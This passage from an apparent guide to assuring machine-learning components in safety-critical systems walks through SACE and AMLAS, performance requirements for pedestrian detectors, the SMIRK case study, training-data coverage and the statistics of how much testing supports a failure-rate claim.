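Version 1.1 mainly revises stage 8, which governs this evidence. In the 2022 version, the verification log described the tests and proofs and argued that they were sufficient. A verification plan now does this, and the log records what the team did, who did it and when, and how they fixed any problems. The verification strategy must also explain how the activities together give adequate coverage. The argument pattern now includes claims that the team carried out its tests and formal proofs in a trustworthy manner, with the log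 as evidence.

The separation helps a reviewer see where the tests departed from the plan. Suppose the plan for the shuttle called for 200 runs towards a dummy with visibility between 50 and 60 metres, but the fog kept lifting and the team did 160 of the runs at 90 metres. A perfect score would then provide little evidence about the fog limit. The guidance does not require the team to freeze the plan before testing starts, so the reviewer should also check the dates to see whether the plan changed after that.

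The revised text mistakenly still uses the claim numbers from 2022, so a team that followed it literally would fill in the formal-proof claim for its tests.

### Recognising the edge of the domain

The shuttle can obey its fog limit only if it can tell when visibility has dropped to that limit. It can't measure visibility directly, so the team uses a proxy, the farthest roadside post that the camera can pick out. SACE's example is a car that uses the trigger for its fast windscreen wipers to judge whether rain is too heavy. This is acceptable because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the limit. The shuttle needs a similar margin. If its estimate of visibility can be 20% too high, it should treat an estimate of 60 metres as the boundary.

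Recognition also takes time. If the shuttle averages its estimates over four seconds to smooth out noise, it travels 40 metres at full speed before it responds, or 20 metres at the reduced speed. Drifting fog could make it switch repeatedly between modes. Hawkins and colleagues suggest a deliberate delay before a system treats itself as back inside its domain, so the shuttle might wait several minutes in clear air before speeding up.

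The limits themselves need checking in combination. SACE gives the example of a vehicle that may drive through fog in daytime if visibility is at least 10 metres and its speed is below 60 miles an hour. Just under that speed, a car covers 10 metres in less than 0.4 seconds and needs about 45 metres to brake on a dry road. If the vehicle depends on cameras, the rule permits unsafe driving, so the speed limit has to fall as visibility does.

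### The minimum-risk strategy

A minimum-risk strategy defines what the system does when it leaves its operating domain. Often the best option is to return to the domain. A submersible that has sunk too deep can rise, but if fog puts the shuttle outside its domain, the shuttle cannot clear the fog. Stopping immediately might leave it in the path of a driver who cannot see it, with passengers getting out onto the road.

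Handing control to a person takes time. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. The shuttle would travel 175 metres in that time at its reduced speed, and a remote operator would see the same fog through the same cameras. SACE's table of transitions makes handover look easier. In the table, giving up control inside the domain should be safe if somebody can take over in time, but that condition is missing for a system already outside it, where taking over is likely to be harder.

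A better strategy for the shuttle is to switch on its warning lights, drive to the next lay-by at walking pace and wait there for staff. The shuttle would then be driving autonomously in conditions that the AMLAS evidence for the detector does not cover, so the team needs other evidence for this last stretch. At walking pace the shuttle stops in little more than a metre, so tests of a short-range sensor in dense fog might be enough. The team would also have to show that a lay-by is always within reach.

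### Published uses

Few teams have published accounts of using SACE. Burroughes, Marsland and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics*, used it to build confidence in the initial design of an AI-assisted glovebox for nuclear decommissioning. Their co-authors include Osborne and Hawkins, who helped develop SACE, so this is not an independent trial. King and Nair (2025), in *The challenges of assuring an eXtra Large Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, applied it to a defence demonstrator. They struggled to find evidence that anyone had used SACE on a real system, especially in defence, and accepted that they would have to work out some of the implementation themselves. They combined SACE with the project's existing engineering models. Both systems were still in development, so neither account can show whether a SACE safety case leads to safe operation.

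The rail industry has a related method called SACRED. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes its seven steps, which also use an operational domain model. SACRED's design step compares the proposed system with existing technology, whereas SACE calls for a justification of each design decision.

Burroughes and colleagues offered their safety case to a trial in which Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), worked with industry to explore possible uses of AI. The report on that trial, ONR/Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, describes workshops that used a mock safety case from the consultancy Adelard for a robotic glovebox. The participants did not think the AI component's reliability could currently be quantified. The main change they identified for autonomous operation was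 an enclosure strong enough to withstand any force the arm could exert in a fault. The argument against a leak would then depend much less on the AI. A team looking only at the learned component could not consider changing the enclosure.

### What SACE leaves to others

SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input. Hawkins and colleagues describe a British consultation on self-driving cars that offered three standards, none of which won a majority: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver. An average can also hide an unfair distribution of risk, since a shuttle could injure fewer people overall than a human driver and still be worse at detecting wheelchair users. Engineers usually judge whether a risk is acceptable, while passengers and pedestrians bear it. SACE requires the team to document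 and communicate the basis for the judgement, but not to obtain anyone's agreement.

The top claim covers the system's entire operating life, but SACE covers only work done before deployment. Suppose airport staff replace the roadside posts with reflective ones that show up farther away in fog. The shuttle would then overestimate visibility, even though nobody had changed the shuttle itself. Only a process that runs throughout its service life could catch this. The workshops on the glovebox found a possible gap in good practice for inspecting, maintaining and testing AI systems. Hawkins and colleagues recommend a companion guide from SASWG, a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, but the guide's later edition, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), leaves out organisation-wide matters such as staff competence.

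SACE also deals with one system at a time. It considers how a shuttle interacts with other machines but not the added risks when several work together. Fog would reach all the airport's shuttles at about the same time. If six headed for a lay-by with room for two, four would be left stopped on the road. Twomey finds a similar problem at sea, where crewless ships and the systems that support them depend on one another in new ways, and argues for a safety case that covers all of them.

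## How is it decided how well a learned component must perform?

Under the SACE requirement, the airport shuttle's detector must report a person at least 25 metres ahead within 0.3 seconds. The team still has to decide how often the detector may fail to do this, because no learned detector succeeds every time. They should justify a target such as 95% or 99.9% by the harm that a failure could cause. The team starts from an acceptable rate of harm, works out what share of it may come from perception errors, and converts that share into a figure that testers can check on recorded images.

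Comparing the detector with human drivers and dividing up a risk budget both help to set its acceptable failure rate. Braking distance determines how early it must detect an object. Some of the numbers used in SMIRK, a simulated emergency-braking system with an unusually well-documented safety case, also come from earlier projects, and these are the hardest to defend.

### Comparison with a human driver

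*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes setting the safety target for the whole system with principles that regulators already use. One is that a system with learned components should be at least as safe overall as a system without them, or as a human. Fault-tree analysis then works backwards from a harmful event through the combinations of failures that could cause it, to give each component its own allowable failure rate. Suppose a robot hits someone only when its camera and its bumper switch both fail. If the two fail independently, a target of one collision in a million encounters allows each to fail once in a thousand. Dong and colleagues consider this kind of approach the most practical for now and expect no fixed answers while the technology is changing so fast.

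Human driving can supply a safety target for the whole vehicle, but it gives little help in setting targets for its components. A driver who overlooks a pedestrian for half a second usually doesn't hit them, so the lapse never appears in crash statistics, and there is no human miss rate per frame to compare with a detector's. National crash figures also include drunk and exhausted drivers, so a standard based on them is easier to meet than one based on a careful driver.

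### Dividing up a risk budget

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found that published safety cases tended to leave out the steps connecting a component's performance to the vehicle's safety. For example, the templates by Bloomfield and colleagues contain a sample claim that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and another that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. The templates don't show how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate.

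To fill the gap, Salay and colleagues treat the acceptable crash rate as a budget and divide it among the hazards that perception errors can cause. For each hazard they multiply three probabilities:

crash rate from one hazard = (how often the dangerous situation arises) × (how often perception fails badly enough in that situation) × (how often such a failure ends in a crash)

The worked example is an automated car that approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. A detector looks for objects in laser scans ten times a second, and a tracker retains each detected object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. The automated car starts braking gently about 35 metres away. Physics and simulation showed that the worst moment for the tracker to drop the stopped car is when the automated car is just under 20 metres away and has slowed to about 29 km/h. If it then accelerates for 0.48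 seconds, even emergency braking cannot prevent a collision. That interval spans five frames, and the tracker retains the stopped car through the first nine misses, so a crash requires at least 14 missed frames.

The longest approach lasts 55 frames. If the detector misses the car in each frame with probability p, and the misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more is:

P(14 or more misses) = sum, over k from 14 to 55, of C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ

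Here C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. On recordings from a German city, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. Salay and colleagues raised these figures to 6.7% and 11% to allow for sampling error. With crowded and ordinary scenes weighted by how common they are, the formula gives an upper bound of about one crash in 10,000 approaches. If the car meets this situation every 500 metres, as the paper assumes, the bound is one crash every 5,000 kilometres, or about 320 per million miles. This bound is cautious, but it covers only one hazard and is already more than three times the sample target of 89 per million miles for all crashes.

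The detector missed a smaller share of frames in crowded scenes, but these scenes still contribute almost nine-tenths of the bound because a sample of 67 frames is too small to rule out a much higher miss rate. More recordings of crowded streets might therefore shrink the bound without any change to the detector.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the requirement for a given crash budget. If the budget allowed one crash of this kind per million miles, the detector could miss the stopped car in about 4.9% of frames. This figure depends entirely on the assumption that misses are independent. If independent misses occurred in 6.7% of frames, nine in a row would occur in about one approach in a billion, and the tracker would almost never lose the car. Nearly all the real danger must then come from cars that the detector misses repeatedly.

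Salay and colleagues acknowledge that misses in successive frames are not independent for unusual cars. If the detector misses such a car once, it will probably miss it in every later frame. Suppose one stopped car in 1,000 is like this. The average miss rate per frame rises by only about 0.1 percentage points, but there is now one crash in every 1,000 approaches, ten times the calculated bound. A requirement that counted objects instead of frames would catch this, for example by limiting the share of stopped cars that the detector misses for nine frames in a row.

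The budget also needs a reserve for hazards nobody has listed. Salay and colleagues suggest basing this reserve on a US catalogue of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. But the catalogue describes how human drivers crash, and automated cars may crash in other ways.

### What braking distance can settle

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) start from the requirement that the car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, and derive three requirements for its detector. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify every pedestrian on or close to it. It must not miss any of them in more than one frame in five, and it must place them within 50 centimetres of their true position.

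The 50 metres is meant to be the distance the car needs to stop comfortably from 60 km/h. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking slows the car by roughly 20 km/h each second, so it stops in three seconds. Its average speed while braking is 30 km/h, so it travels 25 metres. It would cover 50 metres in three seconds only if it did not slow down at all.

The requirement may still be sensible, because the assumed braking is far from comfortable and nearly twice as hard as the emergency braking in the stopped-car example. At the rate that Salay and colleagues call comfortable, a car at 60 km/h needs 69 metres to stop, not counting reaction time, so a detector that works only from 50 metres would be too late. The braking rate therefore needs as much justification as the detector's score. A train may need hundreds of metres to stop. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller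 and Schnitzer, 2025) presents a case study of a driverless regional train, for which machine learning could take over the driver's task of spotting obstacles on the track.

The one-in-five rule has a different basis. The camera takes 30 images a second, the car's computer may be too slow to find every object in every image, and the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. This explains why an isolated miss is harmless, but it doesn't establish that a miss in every fifth frame is acceptable or how often the detector may break the rule.

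Gauerhof and colleagues could not test the rule because they lacked software to track detections from frame to frame, but they did test their detector on single images from a public set of street videos. Averaged over a range of false-alarm settings, it missed 29% of pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall, and 47% of those between 50 and 75 pixels. Pedestrians who appear smaller are generally farther away, and they matter most for a requirement that applies at 50 metres. Most pedestrians in the videos were much closer than that, and none of the videos came from Britain, where the car would drive. The explicit requirements were useful because they showed that the data could not support the safety case.

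### SMIRK: two hazards and six requirements

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, along with its code and data. They believe it is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its creators. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle.

SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately small: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar finds an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a YOLO network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an out-of-distribution detector checks whether the object resembles the training data. The detector compresses the image of the object and rebuilds it, and a poor reconstruction suggests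 that the object is unlike the training data. SMIRK brakes, at full power, only if the object passes this check and some simple sanity checks.

The team identified two hazards. SMIRK may miss a pedestrian, or it may brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but noted that the driver can still brake in that case, while the driver has no chance to counteract ghost braking. This is a reason to be strict about ghost braking on ordinary roads, but it is weaker in SMIRK's domain because much of the danger in a sudden stop comes from traffic behind the car, and the domain has no such traffic.

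Six performance requirements follow. The table gives the results for four of them on the verification data, with and without the filter.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
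| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The other two requirements concern position and speed. The detector must locate a pedestrian to within 50 centimetres, and its largest error was 12.8 centimetres. It must also process at least ten images a second, which allows 100 milliseconds for each, and the slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds.

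The verification data contain 208,884 simulated images, of which 202,712 show a pedestrian. The images use three pedestrian figures, a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker, none of which the developers had used in training. Engineers from a company that had not built the model led the tests and concluded that the detector and filter together meet all the requirements.

### Where the thresholds came from

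Borg and colleagues took the 93% threshold from an example in AMLAS. They write that they validated it for SMIRK, first in a feasibility analysis and later by testing the whole system. But in every system test with a pedestrian, SMIRK detected the person in the first possible frame, so the tests don't show what happens when the detector only just reaches 93%. To justify the threshold, the team could have weakened the detector until it scored 93%, with realistic runs of consecutive misses, and checked whether the simulated car still stopped in time.

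The number also cannot be derived from a higher-level requirement. SMIRK's top safety requirement is to start emergency braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It sets no acceptable rate of collisions or injuries. The four-second trigger, taken from an earlier design, has a better basis because the team checked it against braking distances. At 70 km/h the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which also fits the 80-metre limit in the requirements.

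The team also miscalculated the detection scores, which makes SMIRK look worse on this measure than it is. They divided the number of correct detections by the number of all images, including those without a pedestrian. Within 80 metres, 3.7% of the images had no pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. If more than 7% had been empty, a perfect detector would have failed. If we count only the images with a pedestrian, the detector scores 99.9% on its own and 98.0% with the filter.

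The same choice makes the detector look better on false positives. Judging by the results for each figure, at least 300 of the 330 false positives within 80 metres were simple shapes such as pyramids. Fewer than 5,900 images in that range had no pedestrian, so the detector alone mistook a shape for a person in about 5% of these images. The reported rate of 0.21% is much lower because it also counts the other images, nearly all of which showed a pedestrian.

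### Why misses come in runs

SMIRK's rule about five-frame sequences comes from the work on pedestrian crossings, but SMIRK's camera is slower. Five frames last a sixth of a second at the earlier work's 30 images a second and half a second at SMIRK's ten. A car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 metres in half a second. The rule was reasonable in the earlier work, but it allows a longer gap in SMIRK, so the team should have justified it again.

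The requirement is that in 99% of five-frame sequences the detector should miss no pedestrian in more than one frame, so at most 1% of sequences may contain two or more misses. The results table instead applies a limit of 3%, and the journal version has the same discrepancy. With the filter, SMIRK has two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, which meets the table's limit but not the requirement as written. Without the filter, it meets both but exceeds the limit on false positives, so neither version meets all six requirements as written.

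The limits also fit together poorly. Suppose the detector misses 7% of frames, as the second requirement allows, and the misses are independent:

P(two or more misses in five) = 1 − 0.93⁵ − 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ ≈ 4.2%

A detector that only just meets one requirement would thus fail the other under either limit. To keep bad sequences to 1%, it could miss at most about 3.3% of frames.

Real misses are not independent, as the faded stop sign showed earlier. A pedestrian who walks at 1 metre per second moves only 10 centimetres between SMIRK's frames, so whatever caused a miss in one frame is usually still there in the next. With the filter, SMIRK missed 2.0% of the pedestrian images within 80 metres. Independent misses at that rate would spoil about 0.4% of five-frame sequences, but the measured share was 2.3%, about six times as high. Without the filter, the measured share was about seventy times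 as high as it would be if misses were independent.

For this reason, a miss rate per frame alone cannot show that a car will brake in time. A requirement on sequences of frames is better, but half a second is still short compared with the car's whole approach to a pedestrian. The measure closest to the hazard is the share of pedestrians whom the system detects too late for the car to stop.

### The price of fewer ghosts

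As the team wanted, the filter rejected every simple shape and cut the false positives within 80 metres from 330 to 23. But it also rejected real people, adding 2,762 missed pedestrians, or nine for each false positive removed. All of these extra misses were within 50 metres.

The extra misses were also unevenly spread, with 2,546 for the road worker, 203 for the child and 13 for the businesswoman. Borg and colleagues single out children as the most difficult group and show that SMIRK meets its main limits for them, with 0.81% missed within 50 metres. They do not report the same check for the road worker. Their tables imply that SMIRK missed him in about 9% of his images within 50 metres, which is above the 7% limit, even though SMIRK is also required to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance.

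A plausible reason is that the filter was trained on only three figures, two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. A man in work clothes, whose job puts him on the road, may be as unfamiliar to the filter as a pyramid. Feifel's (2025) dissertation on camera-based pedestrian detection describes the general problem that changes in a vehicle's surroundings can expose weaknesses in its neural network and lead to harmful behaviour.

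One design rule could make such an error worse. Once the filter has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps rejecting it, whatever later images show. The rule suits a domain with a single object in view, and it prevents a later image from reversing the correct rejection of a pyramid. But one wrong rejection could also stop SMIRK from braking for a person at all.

SMIRK was also weak on pedestrians at the edge of the picture, whom the team counts as occluded. The detector alone found 84% of them, and with the filter it found 78%. They appear in only 1,031 images, about 0.5% of the total, so they hardly affect the overall score. But the detector alone missed 165 of them, the same as its total number of misses within 50 metres. This suggests that almost all of its close-range misses were people partly outside the picture, such as someone stepping into the road just ahead of the car.

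### Two collisions that counted as passes

The team then tested the whole system in the simulator. Combinations of distance, speed, direction and type of pedestrian gave 2,430 possible scenarios. The team chose 25 of them so that every pair of conditions occurred together at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25, including the four with the road worker, and avoided a collision in 23. It did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with simple shapes. SMIRK also passed when the team repeated the scenarios with the numbers randomly changed by up to 10%.

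In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 15 metres from a car travelling at 11 m/s, and SMIRK slowed the car to 3.1 m/s before it hit her. In the other, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which hit her at 15.99 m/s. The short distance alone does not explain the second result, because the car had about a second before impact and should have slowed by around 4 m/s if it had braked at the same rate as in the first collision.

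Both scenarios still counted as passes because the test checked only whether SMIRK started emergency braking. A system that always brakes too late would also pass. A better detection score would not have prevented either collision, which shows that good frame-level results do not ensure a safe outcome. Preventing these collisions would require changes to the rest of the car, such as stronger brakes or a lower speed where people may be close to the road. With a risk budget, the team would at least have had to decide how many such collisions they could accept.

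### What the developers learned

Borg and colleagues report that many people in the project struggled to understand the detection scores. A box drawn around a real pedestrian counts as a false positive if it overlaps the true box by less than half. Most of the false positives left after filtering were distant children whom the detector had found but outlined badly, and braking for them would be correct. The team therefore uses the term "ghost braking" only for wrong braking by the whole system, and recommends training so that everyone on a project understands the measures the same way.

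Choosing the model also involved a safety decision. YOLO's standard formula for picking the best model gives 90% of the weight to a score that favors very precise boxes. Borg and colleagues replaced it with a simpler one that requires only an overlap of at least half, partly because assessors would find it easier to interpret. They note that such a formula could also include fairness between groups of pedestrians, though theirs does not.

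The SMIRK team's most serious warning concerns negative examples, the images that teach a detector what is not a pedestrian. Recordings from real roads incidentally include dustbins, signposts, dogs and shadows, but a simulator shows only what somebody puts in it, and SMIRK's scenes hardly varied except for moving clouds. The team had to add images of cylinders to the training data before the network could tell pedestrians from simple shapes. They then tested it on cubes and pyramids, so the low false-positive rate was measured on little that a driver would meet on a country road. The radar data used one signature for all pedestrians and another for all shapes, and the team accepts that more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the system tests. They consider it an open question how to write requirements for negative examples in synthetic data.

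## When are training data and tests enough?

The SMIRK team tested its detector on more than 200,000 images, but those images contained little that a driver would meet on a country road. Because a large data set can still miss the conditions of use, a safety case has to show that the data cover those conditions and that the tests can support the claimed failure rate.

### Four properties of data

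AMLAS requires data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Relevant data resemble what the component will receive in use, and complete data include all the conditions in the robustness requirement. Balanced data contain enough examples of each class. This matters because a model can reach a low total error in training while ignoring a rare class. Accurate data have correct labels, free of distortion from collection or processing. Paterson and colleagues write requirements for all four in the stop-sign example:

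| Property | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images resemble those from the car's own camera and show only signs found on UK roads | The cameras differ but have comparable performance and the same resolution |
| Completeness | Samples exist for every viable combination of conditions | A record of the conditions in each image |
| Balance | Each sign in the Highway Code has the same number of samples | Counts for each sign, after the team merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and dropped surplus speed-limit signs |
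| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Training for the labellers and random checks of their boxes |

Some of this evidence is weak. Two cameras with the same resolution can handle glare differently, so a better check would be to photograph the same signs with both and compare the detector's outputs. Merging the wildlife warnings evens out the counts but adds no new pictures, and it is acceptable only if the car should respond to all of them the same way.

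ISO/PAS 8800, the international guidance on AI safety in road vehicles, has a longer list of data set properties. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives nine of them, including traceability and independence between data sets.

Although balance helps a model learn, verification data need not be balanced or complete, because the verification team uses it to find realistic ways in which the finished model fails. If dense fog appears in one road image in a thousand, 10,000 images in natural proportions would include about ten foggy ones, too few to reveal much. The team therefore collects far more foggy images, which must still be accurate and relevant.

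### Turning the operating domain into a grid

To check completeness, engineers divide each condition in the ODD into levels and look for examples of every combination. The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable:

| Conditions, with four levels each | Full combinations | Pairs of levels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 48 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 240 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 720 |

The last column explains the appeal of pairwise coverage, which requires only that every level of one condition appears at least once with every level of each other condition. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the measure, here for pairs:

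pairwise coverage = (valid pairs that appear in the data) ÷ (all valid pairs)

It also defines a related measure, the share of combinations in the test data that are missing from the training data. A high value means that the test includes conditions that never occurred together in training.

Pairs of conditions matter because conditions interact. *WM-Cov* (2026), a coverage measure for simulated driving, includes pairs on the grounds that failures often come from a combination of context and behaviour. The stop-sign table has 1,728 full combinations but only 183 pairs. If every combination were physically possible, about 20 well-chosen images could cover all the pairs.

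Paterson and colleagues single out the combination of fog, low light and a partly hidden sign as a hard case for human drivers or earlier autonomous systems. These three conditions have 36 combinations of levels, so the 20 images must leave out at least 16 of them. Filling all 1,728 cells would cover every combination, but one image per cell shows only that the detector succeeded once in that cell.

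A grid also omits any condition that nobody listed. The stop-sign grid has no entry for which side of the road traffic drives on, so a grid filled with German images would look complete for a car in Britain. Recorded driving can help reveal such gaps. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures: how much of the ODD the recorded scenarios cover, and how much of the recorded driving fits the catalogue of scenario types. If a tenth of the recordings fit no type, the catalogue is incomplete. Choosing the levels is another weak point. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the criticism that combinatorial methods offer no systematic way to decide what coverage is meaningful.

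### How often each condition occurs

Even a perfect grid doesn't show how often each case occurs, and a failure rate can depend heavily on this, as it did in the delivery robot's night shift. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives an example in which two careful testers disagree for this reason. A classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%, while the other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. If both had weighted their results by the real proportions of cats and dogs in Germany, they would have reported 90.7%.

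Combinatorial test sets have the same problem. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) found that these sets spread tests almost evenly over the grid and that moving from pairs to combinations of three and four made the test data less like the training data.

Weighting lets a team use a deliberately difficult test set and still estimate performance in use, as long as the team knows how common each condition is. Wiesbrock proposes recording these frequencies in a model of the ODD. Engineers enter the frequencies and simple rules for how conditions depend on one another, such as warmer weather in summer, and an algorithm calculates the probability of each combination. The worked example is a self-driving train. This approach is more practical than estimating every combination separately, but if the engineers underestimate how often fog occurs, the weighted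 result will be too optimistic.

### How many tests without a failure?

Suppose a system fails on each demand with probability p, and the demands are independent. The probability that it passes n demands in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim a failure rate below p with 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a system with failure rate p would pass it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

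The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. To claim fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands, a team needs about 3,000 demands without a failure. If one failure occurs, the team needs about 4,740 demands in total to make the same claim.

By the same rule, the team needs 59 independent images without a miss to claim a miss rate below 5% in one cell. Covering all 1,728 cells of the stop-sign table would take about 102,000 images.

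*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence in this sense means that a system with a failure rate above p would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below p.

### The miles needed to compare road deaths

A 2016 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would need to drive without a death, about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance.

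Abbaspour and colleagues report that by early 2026 Waymo had driven more than 100 million autonomous miles and Tesla had collected over 9 billion miles of supervised driving. A large fleet could therefore drive the 275 million miles, but 100 million miles without a death would show only that the death rate is below 3 per 100 million miles, almost three times the human figure. Tesla's miles cannot make up the difference, because a supervising driver can prevent a crash that the software would have caused. Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars are no worse than the average driver, and it would take 27.5 billion to show that they are 100 times safer.

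Aviation has even stricter targets. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued that no feasible amount of testing could establish the failure rates that life-critical software requires. For a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the rule requires 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would need 340 years. Tests can support moderate claims about a component, but a claim this strong needs other evidence, such as a design that stays safe when the component fails.

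### When the rule applies

The rule depends on three conditions, and tests of learned components often break them.

**The trials are independent.** Successive camera frames are not independent, so 3,000 images of the same pedestrian are closer to one trial than to 3,000. Counting separate encounters is safer, though encounters on the same foggy morning are still related. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the statistics to tests in which one failure makes another more likely.

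**The system stays the same.** *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield et al.) requires all the testing behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. A developer that updates its cars every month cannot simply add up the miles driven on different versions, and needs a separate argument for how much of the earlier evidence still applies after an update.

**The tests follow the operational profile.** This condition conflicts with the advice to collect difficult verification data, so a team needs either two test sets, one representative and one difficult, or reliable weights for combining the results.

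### Weighting small regions by use

Dong and colleagues apply the idea of weighting at a much finer scale. Their reliability assessment model has four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that all the inputs in a cell should have the same right answer.
2. Estimate from collected data how often an input in use will fall in each cell.
3. Give the model random inputs from each cell and measure how often it is wrong.
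4. Multiply these two figures for each cell and add up the results, which gives the failure rate in use.

They first tried this on artificial data sets of points in a square, dividing the square into 62,500 cells, or 250,000 for the densest set.

| Data set | Ordinary test error | Average over cells | Weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
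| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the main example, the model makes most of its mistakes near the border between the classes, where many of the points also fall. Weighting by use therefore raises the error estimate from 0.30%, the plain average, to 0.49%.

But all the estimates are below the ordinary test error, and for the sparse data the gap is almost tenfold. If the test points follow the operational profile, as the method assumes of its data, the test error already estimates the same quantity. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap in the main example to the model's robustness. Another possible cause is that the method takes the model's own majority answer as correct in cells that contain no data, since nobody has labelled them. A model that is wrong throughout such a cell therefore gets a perfect score there. This would also explain why the gap is widest for the sparse data.

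The stated uncertainty also needs checking. In the main example, the paper's upper bound at 97.5% confidence is 0.490%, barely above the estimate. Applying the paper's formula to its printed variance gives 0.88%, so either the variance column contains standard deviations or the bound is too low.

Images have far too many possible cells for this procedure. Dong and colleagues instead use a second network to compress each image to a few numbers. They estimate the operational profile from those numbers, then test small regions around a sample of the collected images. Their first case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that must recognise six objects, including a pipe and its own docking cage. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the model, lowered the estimated failure rate.

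The other case study is a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. The same training reduced its mean average precision from 0.98 to nearly 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness. The method is useful for comparing models in this way, but its absolute failure rates are harder to defend in a safety case. They depend on the compression, the estimated profile and the assumption, which Dong and colleagues admit is hard to justify, that errors in different cells are independent. The method also covers only classification, so the position and timing of detections need separate evidence.

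### Starting from partial confidence

The 3/p rule leaves out everything the team knew before testing. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge through a prior, a probability distribution that expresses the assessor's beliefs about the failure rate before the test. When tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and nobody can justify a complete prior.

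Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers". It then considers every prior that fits the statement and reports the lowest confidence that any of them would give. After n miles without a death, the worst prior puts 90% of its weight exactly at the target rate e and 10% just above the rate p that the developer wants to rule out:

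lowest confidence = 0.9(1 − e)ⁿ ÷ [0.9(1 − e)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues find that when p is set to the human rate, 69 million miles are enough for 95% confidence, which is a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence that the vehicle meets the target needs 476 million miles.

Most of the confidence in the first case comes from the prior. Someone already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers must be at least 90% sure that it is no worse than they are, so the driving only has to halve the remaining doubt. The safety case therefore has to justify the 90% with other evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest simple safety systems without machine learning, which engineers can verify conventionally. Good test scores for the neural network would be a much weaker basis.

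The method can also be used to calculate how many more miles are needed when the surroundings change. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, and the company wants to make the same claim in another. If the company is 99% confident that the car will be at least as safe there, it needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence it needs another 170 million, because the worst-case prior gives much more weight to the new city being more dangerous.

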